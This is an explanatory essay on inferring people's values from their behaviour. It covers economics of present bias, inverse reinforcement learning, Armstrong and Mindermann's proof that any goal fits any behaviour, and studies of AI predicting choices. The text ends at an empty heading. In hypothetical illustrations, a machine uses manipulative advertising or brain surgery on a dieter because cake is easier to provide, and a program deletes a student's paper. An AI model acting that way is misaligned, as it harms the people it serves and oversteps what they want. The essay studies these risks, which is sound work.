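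Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices, such as a person's preferences about hypothetical situations. The later paper partly qualifies this, because under some assumptions the choices of people who *don't* maximise expected utility can reveal more about what they believe.

### Waiting until the last minute

Present bias is also hard to identify from behaviour. Someone who pays a parking fine on the last possible day looks like a procrastinator, but he may have been waiting for a day when paying was less trouble. Suppose two men each have two days to pay, and will later lose 10 units if they don't. On each day, paying is equally likely to be easy or hard.

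| | Effort of paying on an easy day | Effort of paying on a hard day | Weight he gives the penalty on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| β = 0.5, and he knows it | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Both men pay on an easy day and never on a hard one. The man without present bias is right not to pay on a hard day, because the effort would be worse for him than the penalty. The present-biased man is making a mistake if he doesn't pay on a hard second day, because he loses 10 units to avoid 6 units of effort. An observer who can't see the effort will see no difference between them.

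Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the net benefit of doing a task is drawn at random from the same distribution each day until a deadline. Whatever their β, people who haven't yet done the task never become less likely to do it as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any pattern in which this chance never falls fits any β, whether people fully foresee their own bias or don't foresee it at all. In one example, a man without present bias and a man with a β of 0.8 have thirty days to pay a fine. Their chances of paying differ by less than 0.5% on every day, and both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they have not paid before.

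Economists can estimate β by assuming a particular statistical distribution for the effort, but the estimate depends heavily on which one they pick. Heidhues and Strack imagined an analyst studying someone with no present bias, whose true β is 1. The analyst knows exactly how likely the person is to act in each of five periods, as well as the true average and spread of the person's payoffs. The payoffs follow a uniform distribution, but if the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the estimate of β is 0.82. It is 0.76 with a logistic distribution, about 0.63 with a Laplace distribution and about 0.56 with an extreme value distribution. The normal distribution also fits the person's behaviour almost perfectly, so the analyst would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

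The analyst could learn more by also knowing how much the person would pay in each period to keep the chance of acting later. With five periods of such data, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 would still fit. With twenty, the analyst could estimate β closely, but only if they already knew how the person discounts the future apart from present bias. Heidhues and Strack stress that their result concerns the timing of tasks, and that other choices, such as paying for commitment, can reveal present bias more directly. They also accept that present bias may be a major reason why people leave things to the last minute, although the delay alone can't show this.

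### Learning goals by watching

Computer scientists face the same kind of problem when they try to build a machine that learns what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes people's actions and infers a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the largest published application used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16–24% better by the researchers' measure.

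These programs usually assume that people pick the best option, apart from random slips. Even under that assumption, the same behaviour can fit several reward functions. Here are two that would explain why a woman goes to the gym every evening.

| | Reward for setting off | Reward for finishing the session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be fit | −6 | 10 | 4 |
| She enjoys setting off | 2 | 2 | 4 |

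Now suppose the road floods and she would have to turn back every time. She will stay at home if she wants to be fit, but will still set off every evening if she enjoys setting off. An observer who saw her only in dry weather could predict her behaviour perfectly and still not know what she would do in a flood. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the corresponding problem for beliefs, which is what an AI might do in new surroundings when we are unsure how it thinks the world works.

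Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments can reveal her reward function, up to a constant, if she pursues her rewards rationally. Economists usually also assume that her beliefs match the true odds. They can instead infer beliefs from known goals. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win each game, and inferred from their serves how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

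### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer if we don't assume that people are rational. Their model of a person has three parts:

- A *reward function*, *R*, gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. It represents what he wants.
- A *policy*, π, states what he does in every situation.
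- A *planner*, *P*, turns reward functions into policies. It contains all his reasoning, habits and biases.

A planner and a reward function fit the person if the planner turns that reward function into his actual policy, or *P*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that we already know a person's whole policy, including what he would do in situations he will never meet. Watching him for longer, or in new environments, would therefore teach us nothing. The remaining task is to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

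In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. For any policy π and reward function *R*, we can define a planner that produces π whatever reward function we give it. It therefore produces π when given *R*, so the pair fits. They admit that the proof is trivial, but it means that behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

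A dieter eats fruit at lunch and cake in the evening. Most of us would say that he wants to be slim but gives in when he is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs, which they call "degenerate", that fit any policy, including the dieter's.

| Planner | Reward function | Why he eats the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what he does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and just behaves this way |
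| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Cake in the evening is exactly what he wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | He hates cake in the evening and always does what he hates most |

The greedy pair resembles the crudest form of revealed preference, in which people want whatever they do. The anti-greedy pair adds a minus sign to both the planner and the reward function, and these cancel out to give the same behaviour.

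### How much a wrong guess could cost

A machine helping the dieter would act very differently depending on which pair it adopted. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage from a wrong choice by *regret*, the difference between the most reward a person could have received and what he actually gets. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

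To see why, suppose the dieter's reward function gives him either 1 for fruit and −1 for cake, or the reverse. A machine that serves him the wrong food has a regret of 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average and its regret is 1 either way. It cannot do better in both cases, because anything that helps a dieter who wants fruit hurts one who wants cake by the same amount.

This limits what the machine can guarantee, but doesn't mean it will usually do so badly. The danger is greater if the machine can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine one that could use manipulative advertising, drugs or brain surgery. Suppose the dieter would eat cake all day after an operation. We would say the surgeon had overridden what he wants. But his behaviour fits equally well with the interpretation that he wants to be slim if nobody operates and to eat cake if somebody does.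 A machine that used the second interpretation might operate on him because cake is easier to provide than slimness.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule does not clearly rule out the idea that the dieter hates everything he does, although it seems well suited to doing so.

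They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest pair of any kind that fits the dieter has a program 1,000,000 bits long. Applying its planner to its reward function gives his policy, and a few more instructions, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does", turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these instructions take 100 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,100 bits. So all three are always close in complexity to the simplest pair possible.

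The same reasoning applies to the sensible pair and its opposite. In the opposite pair, the dieter wants to be fat, but his planner picks actions that work against his goal. He eats fruit at lunch because the planner is working as usual, and cake in the evening because tiredness makes him do what he wants by mistake. We can produce this pair from the sensible one by adding two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

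Both results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could have a very short name and every other pair a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, which can express the extra steps briefly.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem either. The greedy planner would be slow if it had to recompute the dieter's action for each option it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner able to read the reward function's program could detect this pattern and go straight to the answer. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it would still allow others, such as one whose planner is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

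Armstrong and Mindermann have proved only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, which could still be the sensible one. If it is, even a small advantage might be enough to favour it, because the usual simplicity prior halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit. A degenerate pair 20 bits longer would start out about a million times less likely. To show that Occam's razor misleads us, they also need the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and give three arguments for it.

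Their first argument is that a sensible account of someone's errors contains a lot of detail. For example, it would have to state how far an irrelevant number moves what he will pay for wine, and why the effect is different for chocolate. They also argue that his behaviour doesn't already contain this detail, because people disagree about what counts as an error. The Allais problem divides people, and some change their minds after reading an argument. A particular way of separating goals from errors would therefore partly reflect the culture and history of whoever did it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate the two and have not found one.

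These arguments are much weaker than the proofs. A NIPS referee who reviewed an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) called the assumption that a sensible pair is complex "strong" and unjustified. The referee found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, but had also asked for more rigorous support.

### The comparison with physics

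Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists look for initial conditions and laws that together produce everything that happens. They could instead say that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a list of every event that followed. We can build this theory from the correct one with a few extra instructions, so it is nearly as simple as the simplest possible theory. The correct laws are complicated too, and physicists are still looking for them. Kokotajlo argued that if Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning were sound, it would also show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics, and few philosophers of science would accept that on these grounds.

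He also argued that the sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. The shortest full description of what the dieter does might state that he wants to be slim and then list the ways he goes wrong. The indifferent planner also has to describe everything the dieter does, so its shortest program would include the same wish. It would be slightly longer than the sensible pair because it would need extra instructions to treat that wish as part of the machinery and record his goal as zero. The sensible pair could therefore be the simplest option however much detail about wine and chocolate it needs.

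Armstrong replied that physicists mainly try to predict events, which corresponds to working out a person's policy. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do, but someone studying a person's goals would still have to decide which parts of the policy were goals and which were errors.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up to the paper, illustrates the difference with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations predict. An engineer who used this theory would build the same bridge as one who used Einstein's. Two accounts of a person's goals can also make identical predictions, but a machine might act very differently depending on which one it used. A commenter gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. We might say that he would rather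 not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. We could equally say that he wants heroin, since he would probably seek it out once he had tried it, and that avoiding it is his mistake. With suitable assumptions about his errors, either explanation predicts everything he does.

Armstrong also argued that the sensible pair is more complex. On the indifferent and greedy accounts, the dieter never makes an error. On the sensible account, he makes errors of different sizes in different situations, so the pair contains both his behaviour and a long record of his mistakes. Armstrong compared this to two compressed computer files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that has to be larger because it unpacks into the same picture plus a second, unrelated one.

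Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needed to prove. If the shortest way to generate the behaviour already involves working out the dieter's goals and errors, recording his mistakes adds no length. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but thought it unlikely because nobody has found a simple way to infer errors from behaviour.

I would expect the shortest description of a person's behaviour to be a description of how his brain works.

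It is doubtful that the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour would mention a single goal, given the evidence that people often construct their preferences as they go. One commenter similarly said it would be astonishing if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove what they did. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo suspects that Occam's razor is not enough to identify people's goals. His objection shows that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't established their conjecture, but not that it is false. The objection also doesn't rule out the interpretation that a dieter wants to be fat and consistently chooses what serves that goal worst. A program that picks the lowest-scoring option is no longer than one that picks the highest, so it is hard to see why simplicity would favour the sensible pairing of goal and decision rule over its opposite.

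### The donor who gives badly

Kokotajlo gave an example where we do seem to use simplicity to infer what someone wants. Suppose a man says he wants to help the poor, but he gives little, gives where others can see, and picks ineffective charities. We could accept his stated goal and add a separate excuse for each fact. Or we could say he wants other people, and himself, to believe he cares about the poor. The second explanation is much simpler, and many people would find it more convincing for that reason.

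Simler and Hanson favour this kind of explanation, and it has the same weakness here. The man might pick ineffective charities because he has never compared them, which is a single, common mistake. If someone showed him a better charity and he switched, even for anonymous gifts, the simple explanation would look much worse. Simplicity helps us choose between these two explanations because we have already ruled out others, such as that he wants nothing, or that he hates the poor and keeps helping them by accident. The example therefore shows that simplicity is useful once we have a short list of sensible explanations, but not that it could produce the list.

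### Questions about what would have happened

Armstrong's contrast with physics is too sharp in one respect, because physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. Kokotajlo's example is whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if we had posted the launch codes on the internet. According to the theory whose only law is a list of events, changing the initial conditions doesn't change later events, so posting the codes would have been harmless. Two theories that fit everything that actually happens can therefore have dangerously different implications for what we should do.

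Commenters suggested two ways in which physics is still easier. First, we can treat the question as a prediction, by describing a world in which someone has just posted the codes and asking what happens next. Second, physicists see the same laws operate under many different conditions. With a person, we see only one policy and never the same planner with a different reward function, so we can't tell whether the planner or the reward function is responsible for what he does.

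If we pay a dieter £100 to eat fruit and he eats it, we learn that he can respond to a reward. To learn more, we have to assume something about how he weighs the money against what he already wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result already covers such experiments, because the dieter's policy includes what he would do for £100.

Another commenter proposed using what people say to infer their goals. The dieter would surely deny that he wants nothing, and he may well add that he would eat fruit if he had more self-control. Armstrong answered that talking is also behaviour. We need some reason to treat the dieter's words as evidence about his goals, since the indifferent planner can produce his denials as easily as his meals. This seems right, but it is a modest assumption that people often tell the truth about what they want, and we constantly make such assumptions about each other. Armstrong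 and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Practical methods for inferring preferences build in such assumptions.

### Looking inside the brain

The theorems concern only what a person does, so they don't limit what we might learn from how he does it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Only one hand could beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. She can fold or call, and she calls. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

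Suppose that Alice is a computer program and we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. We could tell which version she was by reading the code, even though we couldn't tell from her decision.

This works only if the labels in the code are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else. Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents, usually by studying its causes and effects.

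Even so, looking inside the brain could rule out many explanations. Suppose a neuroscientist found that one signal in the dieter's brain rises with how good a food tastes, another rises with how healthy it is, and he eats whatever scores highest when his brain combines the two. The indifferent planner would then be a poor description of him, because his choices depend on how he evaluates the food. A scan might also help with Anna and Beth. If a signal changed when a woman read new evidence about exercise but stayed the same when we changed the prizes, we would have good reason to call it a belief. This assumes that beliefs respond to evidence and not to prizes, which hardly anyone would reject.

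Deciding what counts as an error would be harder. Suppose the scans also showed that the dieter's brain gives taste more weight in the evening. We would know why he eats the cake, and could predict when he would eat it next. But the change could be a fault in how he pursues a constant goal, or it could mean that he cares more about taste in the evening. Kokotajlo expects a mature science of the brain to describe many interacting parts, with no clean division into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct.

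## What can be inferred about values with added assumptions and other evidence

Researchers can't separate a person's goals from her errors using her behaviour alone, but they can usually also ask her questions and make assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that she prefers more money to less. Economists and computer scientists have built several methods for inferring values this way, each relying on a different assumption. Some are much more informative than others about the woman who stays at home.

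### Bets that reveal a mistake

Suppose someone has just watched a fair coin land heads six times, and we let her bet on the next flip. She bets on tails, even though a correct bet on tails gives her only a 45% chance of winning $1, compared with 55% for a correct bet on heads.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, use this example to show how we can learn about a person's errors and her wants together. They assume that she wants the dollar equally whichever way the coin lands, and that she prefers a higher chance of winning it. If *p* is the chance she gives to tails, her bet makes sense only if

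0.45*p* > 0.55(1 − *p*),

so she must think that tails has more than a 55% chance. The coin is fair, so she is wrong.

Knowing about her error helps us interpret her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she thinks the coin is "due" to change, she is asking for blueberries in the case she finds more likely, so she must prefer them. If we assumed instead that she just enjoys betting on changes, we could not infer her taste in fruit from these choices.

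Kőszegi and Rabin also describe Fiona, who values a sum of money at its square root and thinks tails has a 55% chance after six heads. At that point she would prefer a bet paying $8 for heads and $12 for tails to one paying $12 for heads and $8.50 for tails. Before any flips, she would prefer the second bet. An observer who assumed she had the odds right would find her attitude to money erratic, but one utility function explains all her choices once we allow for her mistake.

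We can use the same method to find out what people expect of themselves. Suppose we offer a woman a few cents for either exercising or watching television tomorrow, and she chooses in advance which one will earn the money. She always chooses exercise, then watches television. When we ask which of the two she would like as her only option, she picks exercise. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she wants her future self to exercise and overestimates her self-control.

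The bet must be too small to change whether she exercises, because otherwise she might bet on exercise to give herself a reason to do it. The method also works poorly for someone who exercises one day in four, because a bet she usually loses may still be worth making as an incentive. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to recover beliefs in such cases. This seriously limits the method for gym visits, because the effort they take varies from one evening to the next.

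Bets can also show that someone made a mistake without showing which mistake it was. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but asks for anaesthetic when the time comes. Perhaps she could not imagine how bad the pain would be, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her interests. Or perhaps she understood the pain but lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide.

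An observer who knows only that the prediction failed cannot tell which choice to respect, but further evidence might help. If women's predictions depend on how much pain they are in when they make them, a failure of imagination is the more likely explanation, because a lack of self-control would not make the predictions vary this way.

### Asking people what they believe and how they feel

A simpler way to learn someone's beliefs is to ask them. The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that surveys should ask people for probabilities, because researchers who see only choices usually have to assume what people believe.

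Suppose the woman goes to the gym only when a visit takes less than 8 units of effort. If she acts on her wants and beliefs, then *pV* = 8, where *p* is the chance she gives to exercise working and *V* is the benefit if it does. *V* is 8 if she says that exercise is certain to work, and 40 if she says that it has a one in five chance. We can use her answer to distinguish a weak goal from a pessimistic belief, which we could not do from her behaviour alone.

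This assumes that she answers honestly and relies on the same belief when she decides whether to go. Some people say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. The method also assumes that she picks the best option given her values and beliefs. A woman with a *V* of 40 who is sure that exercise works, but often fails to act on this, could give the same answer and make the same visits as a woman with a *V* of 8, so asking about beliefs would not distinguish them.

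Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that we may also need measures of how people feel. They describe a person who would be happier without access to sweets, but who would feel weak and humiliated if he got rid of them himself. So he never does, and his choices look the same as those of someone who enjoys sweets and isn't troubled by temptation. We could learn which he is by checking whether he is happier when someone else takes the sweets away.

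The economist Douglas Bernheim doubts that reported happiness can settle such questions. He points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) that people have to decide for themselves what each number on a happiness scale means. Suppose they use 4 on a seven-point scale for their usual state. If their lives improve greatly and stay that way, their average answer will soon be 4 again, although they are much better off. This objection has less force over short periods. The person with the sweets is unlikely to redefine his scale within a week, so comparing his good and bad days could still be informative.

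### Respecting only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that doesn't require people to have a utility function. Under this method, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses each, the method does not rank them. Its main assumption is that her choices deserve respect, either because they are usually a good guide to her well-being or because people have a right to decide for themselves.

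For example, someone might accept anything between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how we ask. In a later paper, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person, and does not try to narrow the range. The business students whose offers for wine depended on their social security numbers would also have a range of values and no single correct price.

The method gives usable advice even when choices run in a circle. Suppose a woman picks A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C. No utility function fits these choices. If she picks A when all three are available, the method ranks A above B and B above C, but it does not rank A against C, because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. The rankings can never form a circle, because she has to choose something when offered all three. If they put A above B, B above C and C above A, she could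 not choose any of them, since each would rank below another available option.

To apply the method, we have to decide which features of a situation belong to the option and which are only circumstances of the choice. Bernheim suggests asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose for the person. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. A person's hunger while eating a meal also belongs to the option, because it affects what the meal is like, but her hunger while choosing the meal is only a circumstance of the choice.

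One objection is that we can often infer little about a person's values with this method. For example, the woman with a β of 0.5 gets 10 units of benefit the day after a visit.

| Effort of a visit | Choice on Sunday | Choice on Monday | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Go | Go | Going is better |
| Between 5 and 10 | Go | Stay at home | None |
| Above 10 | Stay at home | Stay at home | Staying at home is better |

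The method gives no answer in the middle row, which contains every visit that she plans and then abandons. Bernheim accepts that it is "not especially discerning" when choices conflict a great deal, but argues that any stronger rule of this kind would have to overrule some of her choices. There are at least two ways to do that here, and the two accounts below both predict exactly what she does when a visit takes 6 units of effort.

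| Account | Weight she would give to today, tomorrow and the day after if she made no error | True value of the visit on Sunday | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives too much weight to the present | 1, 1, 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Staying at home on Monday |
| She gives too much weight to the more distant future | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5 | Planning on Sunday to go |

Most economists find the top row more natural. Bernheim argues that her choices give them no reason to prefer it, and that economists will always be able to devise several such accounts and disagree about them.

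Bernheim and Rangel do allow us to set aside some choices, mainly those that rest on a factual error. In the later paper, Bernheim imagines Norma, who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers seeing bananas in it, but the yellow box contains pears and the red one apples. We should ignore this choice and respect the one she would make with the boxes open. Similarly, we could disregard the woman's choice to stay home one evening if she made it because she had forgotten the sessions that made her feel better.

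This makes the method more useful, but it doesn't help with the visits she abandons while knowing all the facts. Inferring her values from those visits requires more assumptions about how her mind works.

### Modelling a person's biases

Computer scientists often want a machine to act on what it infers about a person's goals, so they have to reach some conclusion. One approach is to model a particular bias, then work out which goals would have led someone with that bias to behave as the person did.

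*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a diner walking through a small town. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she stops and eats there. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started, and if she had simply wanted the cafe, she would have kept walking.

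Present bias explains both parts of her walk. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 units to her and a meal at the cafe is worth *C*. She divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *d*. From her starting point, the closer doughnut shop is three steps away, the one on her route is four, and the cafe is six.

- At the start, the closer doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the cafe *C*/7. She sets off for the cafe only if *C* is more than 10.5.
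- Outside the doughnut shop on her route, a doughnut is worth 6 and the cafe, now two steps away, is worth *C*/3. She stops only if *C* is less than 18.

So she prefers the cafe, but not by enough to resist a doughnut in front of her. An observer who looked only at what she ate would conclude that she prefers the doughnut.

Another diner avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the cafe. She may have the same bias but know about it. If the detour takes eight steps, she chooses it over the closer doughnut only if *C*/9 is more than 1.5, so *C* must be more than 13.5. She needs the detour only if *C* is less than 18, since otherwise she could walk past the shop without stopping for a doughnut. An observer who ignored her bias might infer that she likes long walks.

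Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, biases and random slips are, given what the diner did. In one test, the diner ate doughnuts on two occasions out of three, but the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version that did not allow for present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The 0.59 figure is not much better than even, and it rose when Evans and colleagues changed the program's starting assumptions to make frequent slips less likely.

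The program can also account for false beliefs. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the second diner may have been heading there thinking it was open. Her route alone doesn't show whether she was avoiding doughnuts or looking for noodles, so the program treats both explanations as possible.

To check that these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the two walks to 120 people, who had already seen the diner go to the cafe twice. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. This shows that the program's inferences about people somewhat resemble ours, but not that ours are correct, since both may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as a temptation.

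### Learning the biases from data

A program that looks for the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A program that accounted only for present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

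Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that any goal fits any behaviour, so Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person makes decisions in the same way across similar tasks, and either that we already know what she wants in some of those tasks or that her decisions are close to the best ones.

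Shah and colleagues used a neural network to learn how simulated agents made decisions and to infer from this what the agents wanted. The agents moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some were present-biased, some overestimated or underestimated their chance of slipping, and some could see only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

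| What the program assumed | Share of the available reward, averaged over all agents |
|---|---|
| It knew the agents' goals in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The agents were close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| The agents were rational apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| The agents were perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Nothing about how good the agents' decisions were | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped, but less than a better planning program would have. For present-biased agents who did not foresee their bias and made no random slips, an exact planner that wrongly treated them as almost perfectly rational achieved 96%. The neural network that learned their biases achieved 87.5% when no goals were known and 91% when some were. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, programs would need to combine learning with existing knowledge about human biases.

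The program in the last row of the table started with no assumption that the agents were good at getting what they wanted, and it learned almost nothing about their goals. Yet it predicted their behaviour better than the other programs did. When the walls of the grid moved, it predicted 72% of the moves of perfectly rational agents, compared with 64% for the program that started by assuming they were nearly optimal. A program can therefore predict what someone will do well without being able to infer what she wants.

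### How wrong a model can be

Any model of human biases will be wrong in some respects, which statisticians call misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much such errors affect what we infer about someone's goals. Small errors in the model are tolerable if they cause only small errors about the goals, but if they can cause large ones, a more accurate model may not help until it is almost perfect.

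Researchers have worked out, for each of the standard models, exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the model before the inferences fail. Even small departures can matter. For example, the usual model of random slips makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e<sup>*U*</sup>, where *U* is the option's utility. If a woman goes to the gym on 99% of evenings, the model implies that going is worth ln(99) ≈ 4.6 units more to her than staying at home. If she goes on 99.99% of evenings, the difference is about 9.2. Suppose she would have gone on 99.99% of evenings, but burst pipes and late trains kept her at home on about one evening in a hundred. An observer who treated those evenings as slips would put the difference at about 4.6, half its true value, although he had misread only about 1% of her behaviour.

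Skalse and Abate also describe experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021). The experiments confirmed that an observer with the wrong model of a person's biases can make large errors about her goals, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Chan and co-authors also found that a biased person can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational one, if the observer has the right model of her bias.

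The diner example shows how this can happen. If she never felt tempted, she would walk to the cafe whether it was worth 7 units or 70, so an observer would learn only that she preferred it to a doughnut. Because she is present-biased and stops on the way, the observer also learns that the cafe is worth less than 18 units, which puts a limit on how strong her preference is.

### People who are still learning what they like

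Most of these models assume that the way a person chooses stays the same while we observe her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It considers someone who tries different kinds of film before she discovers that she likes thrillers most. A program that recommends films to her has to learn her tastes while she is still learning them herself.

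What a program can infer about a person's preferences from her choices depends on how she learns. Suppose only that her choices improve until, on average, she does almost as well as if she had always picked the best option. The program can then identify her favourite by predicting that her most recent choice is the best one, and its predictions will be almost as good as her choices.

If someone watches thrillers every night, her choices may reveal nothing about her other tastes. She might find everything else unbearable, or she might like all films equally and have settled on thrillers by chance. Both explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

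The program can learn much more if she keeps making slips, and makes serious slips less often than minor ones. Suppose she settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. In the model of random slips above, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 units more to her than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) = 1.10 units more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under this kind of assumption, a program that just counts her choices will come close to her true reward function, provided her own estimates of what she likes become accurate quickly enough. The guarantee is weaker for options she rarely picks. The program also needs an accurate estimate of how prone she is to slips. If that estimate is too high, the program will exaggerate how much she prefers one genre to another.

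Both models assume that people eventually learn. That seems reasonable for films, because the woman finds out within two hours whether she enjoyed one, but it is much less plausible for exercise. If we assumed that her choices were bound to improve, we would conclude from years of evenings at home that home was the best place for her. The experienced payday borrowers still seemed to want to borrow less, which is a reason to doubt that inference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not capture the limits on human reasoning.

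### Written instructions and past choices

People increasingly ask AI systems to make decisions for them, and can either describe what they want or show the system their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two methods. In the study, 267 American adults made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI to make similar choices on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given a participant's first 13 choices, and another was given only the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the new choices.

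| Information given to the AI | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 past choices | 74% |

As few as two past choices, if they were not too easy, predicted new choices about as well as the instructions did. Most of the gap seems to exist because participants struggled to put their preferences into words. Claude described each participant's preferences based on their first 13 choices, and an AI that saw only this description predicted 73% of the new choices.

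Individual results varied widely around these averages. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and written instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. People were also poor judges of which would work better for them. When Ellis and Huang let them choose, participants for whom one method was better picked it 56% of the time, which could easily be luck. Written instructions did worst for people whose first choices often broke the independence axiom, as people often do in the Allais problem.

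These results show which kind of information better predicts what people will choose. They show which better conveys what people *want* only if the later choices matched what people wanted. Suppose a participant instructs the AI to follow the independence axiom, then breaks it herself in the new choices. An AI that followed her instructions would score lower than one that copied her inconsistency. But some people who endorse an axiom and then break it revise their choices to fit the axiom when they see the conflict, so their instructions may have been the better guide to what they wanted.

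The problem is much worse for the woman and the gym. An AI that had seen her stay at home on 13 evenings would predict the same for the next 13, and would probably be right. An AI that had read "I want to exercise three times a week" would keep predicting visits that never happened. By Ellis and Huang's measure, the first AI understands her better, although it would never help her do what she says she wants. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when present bias or a wish to look good makes people's words differ from their choices, their true preferences may be unclear.

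### Clicks and considered wishes

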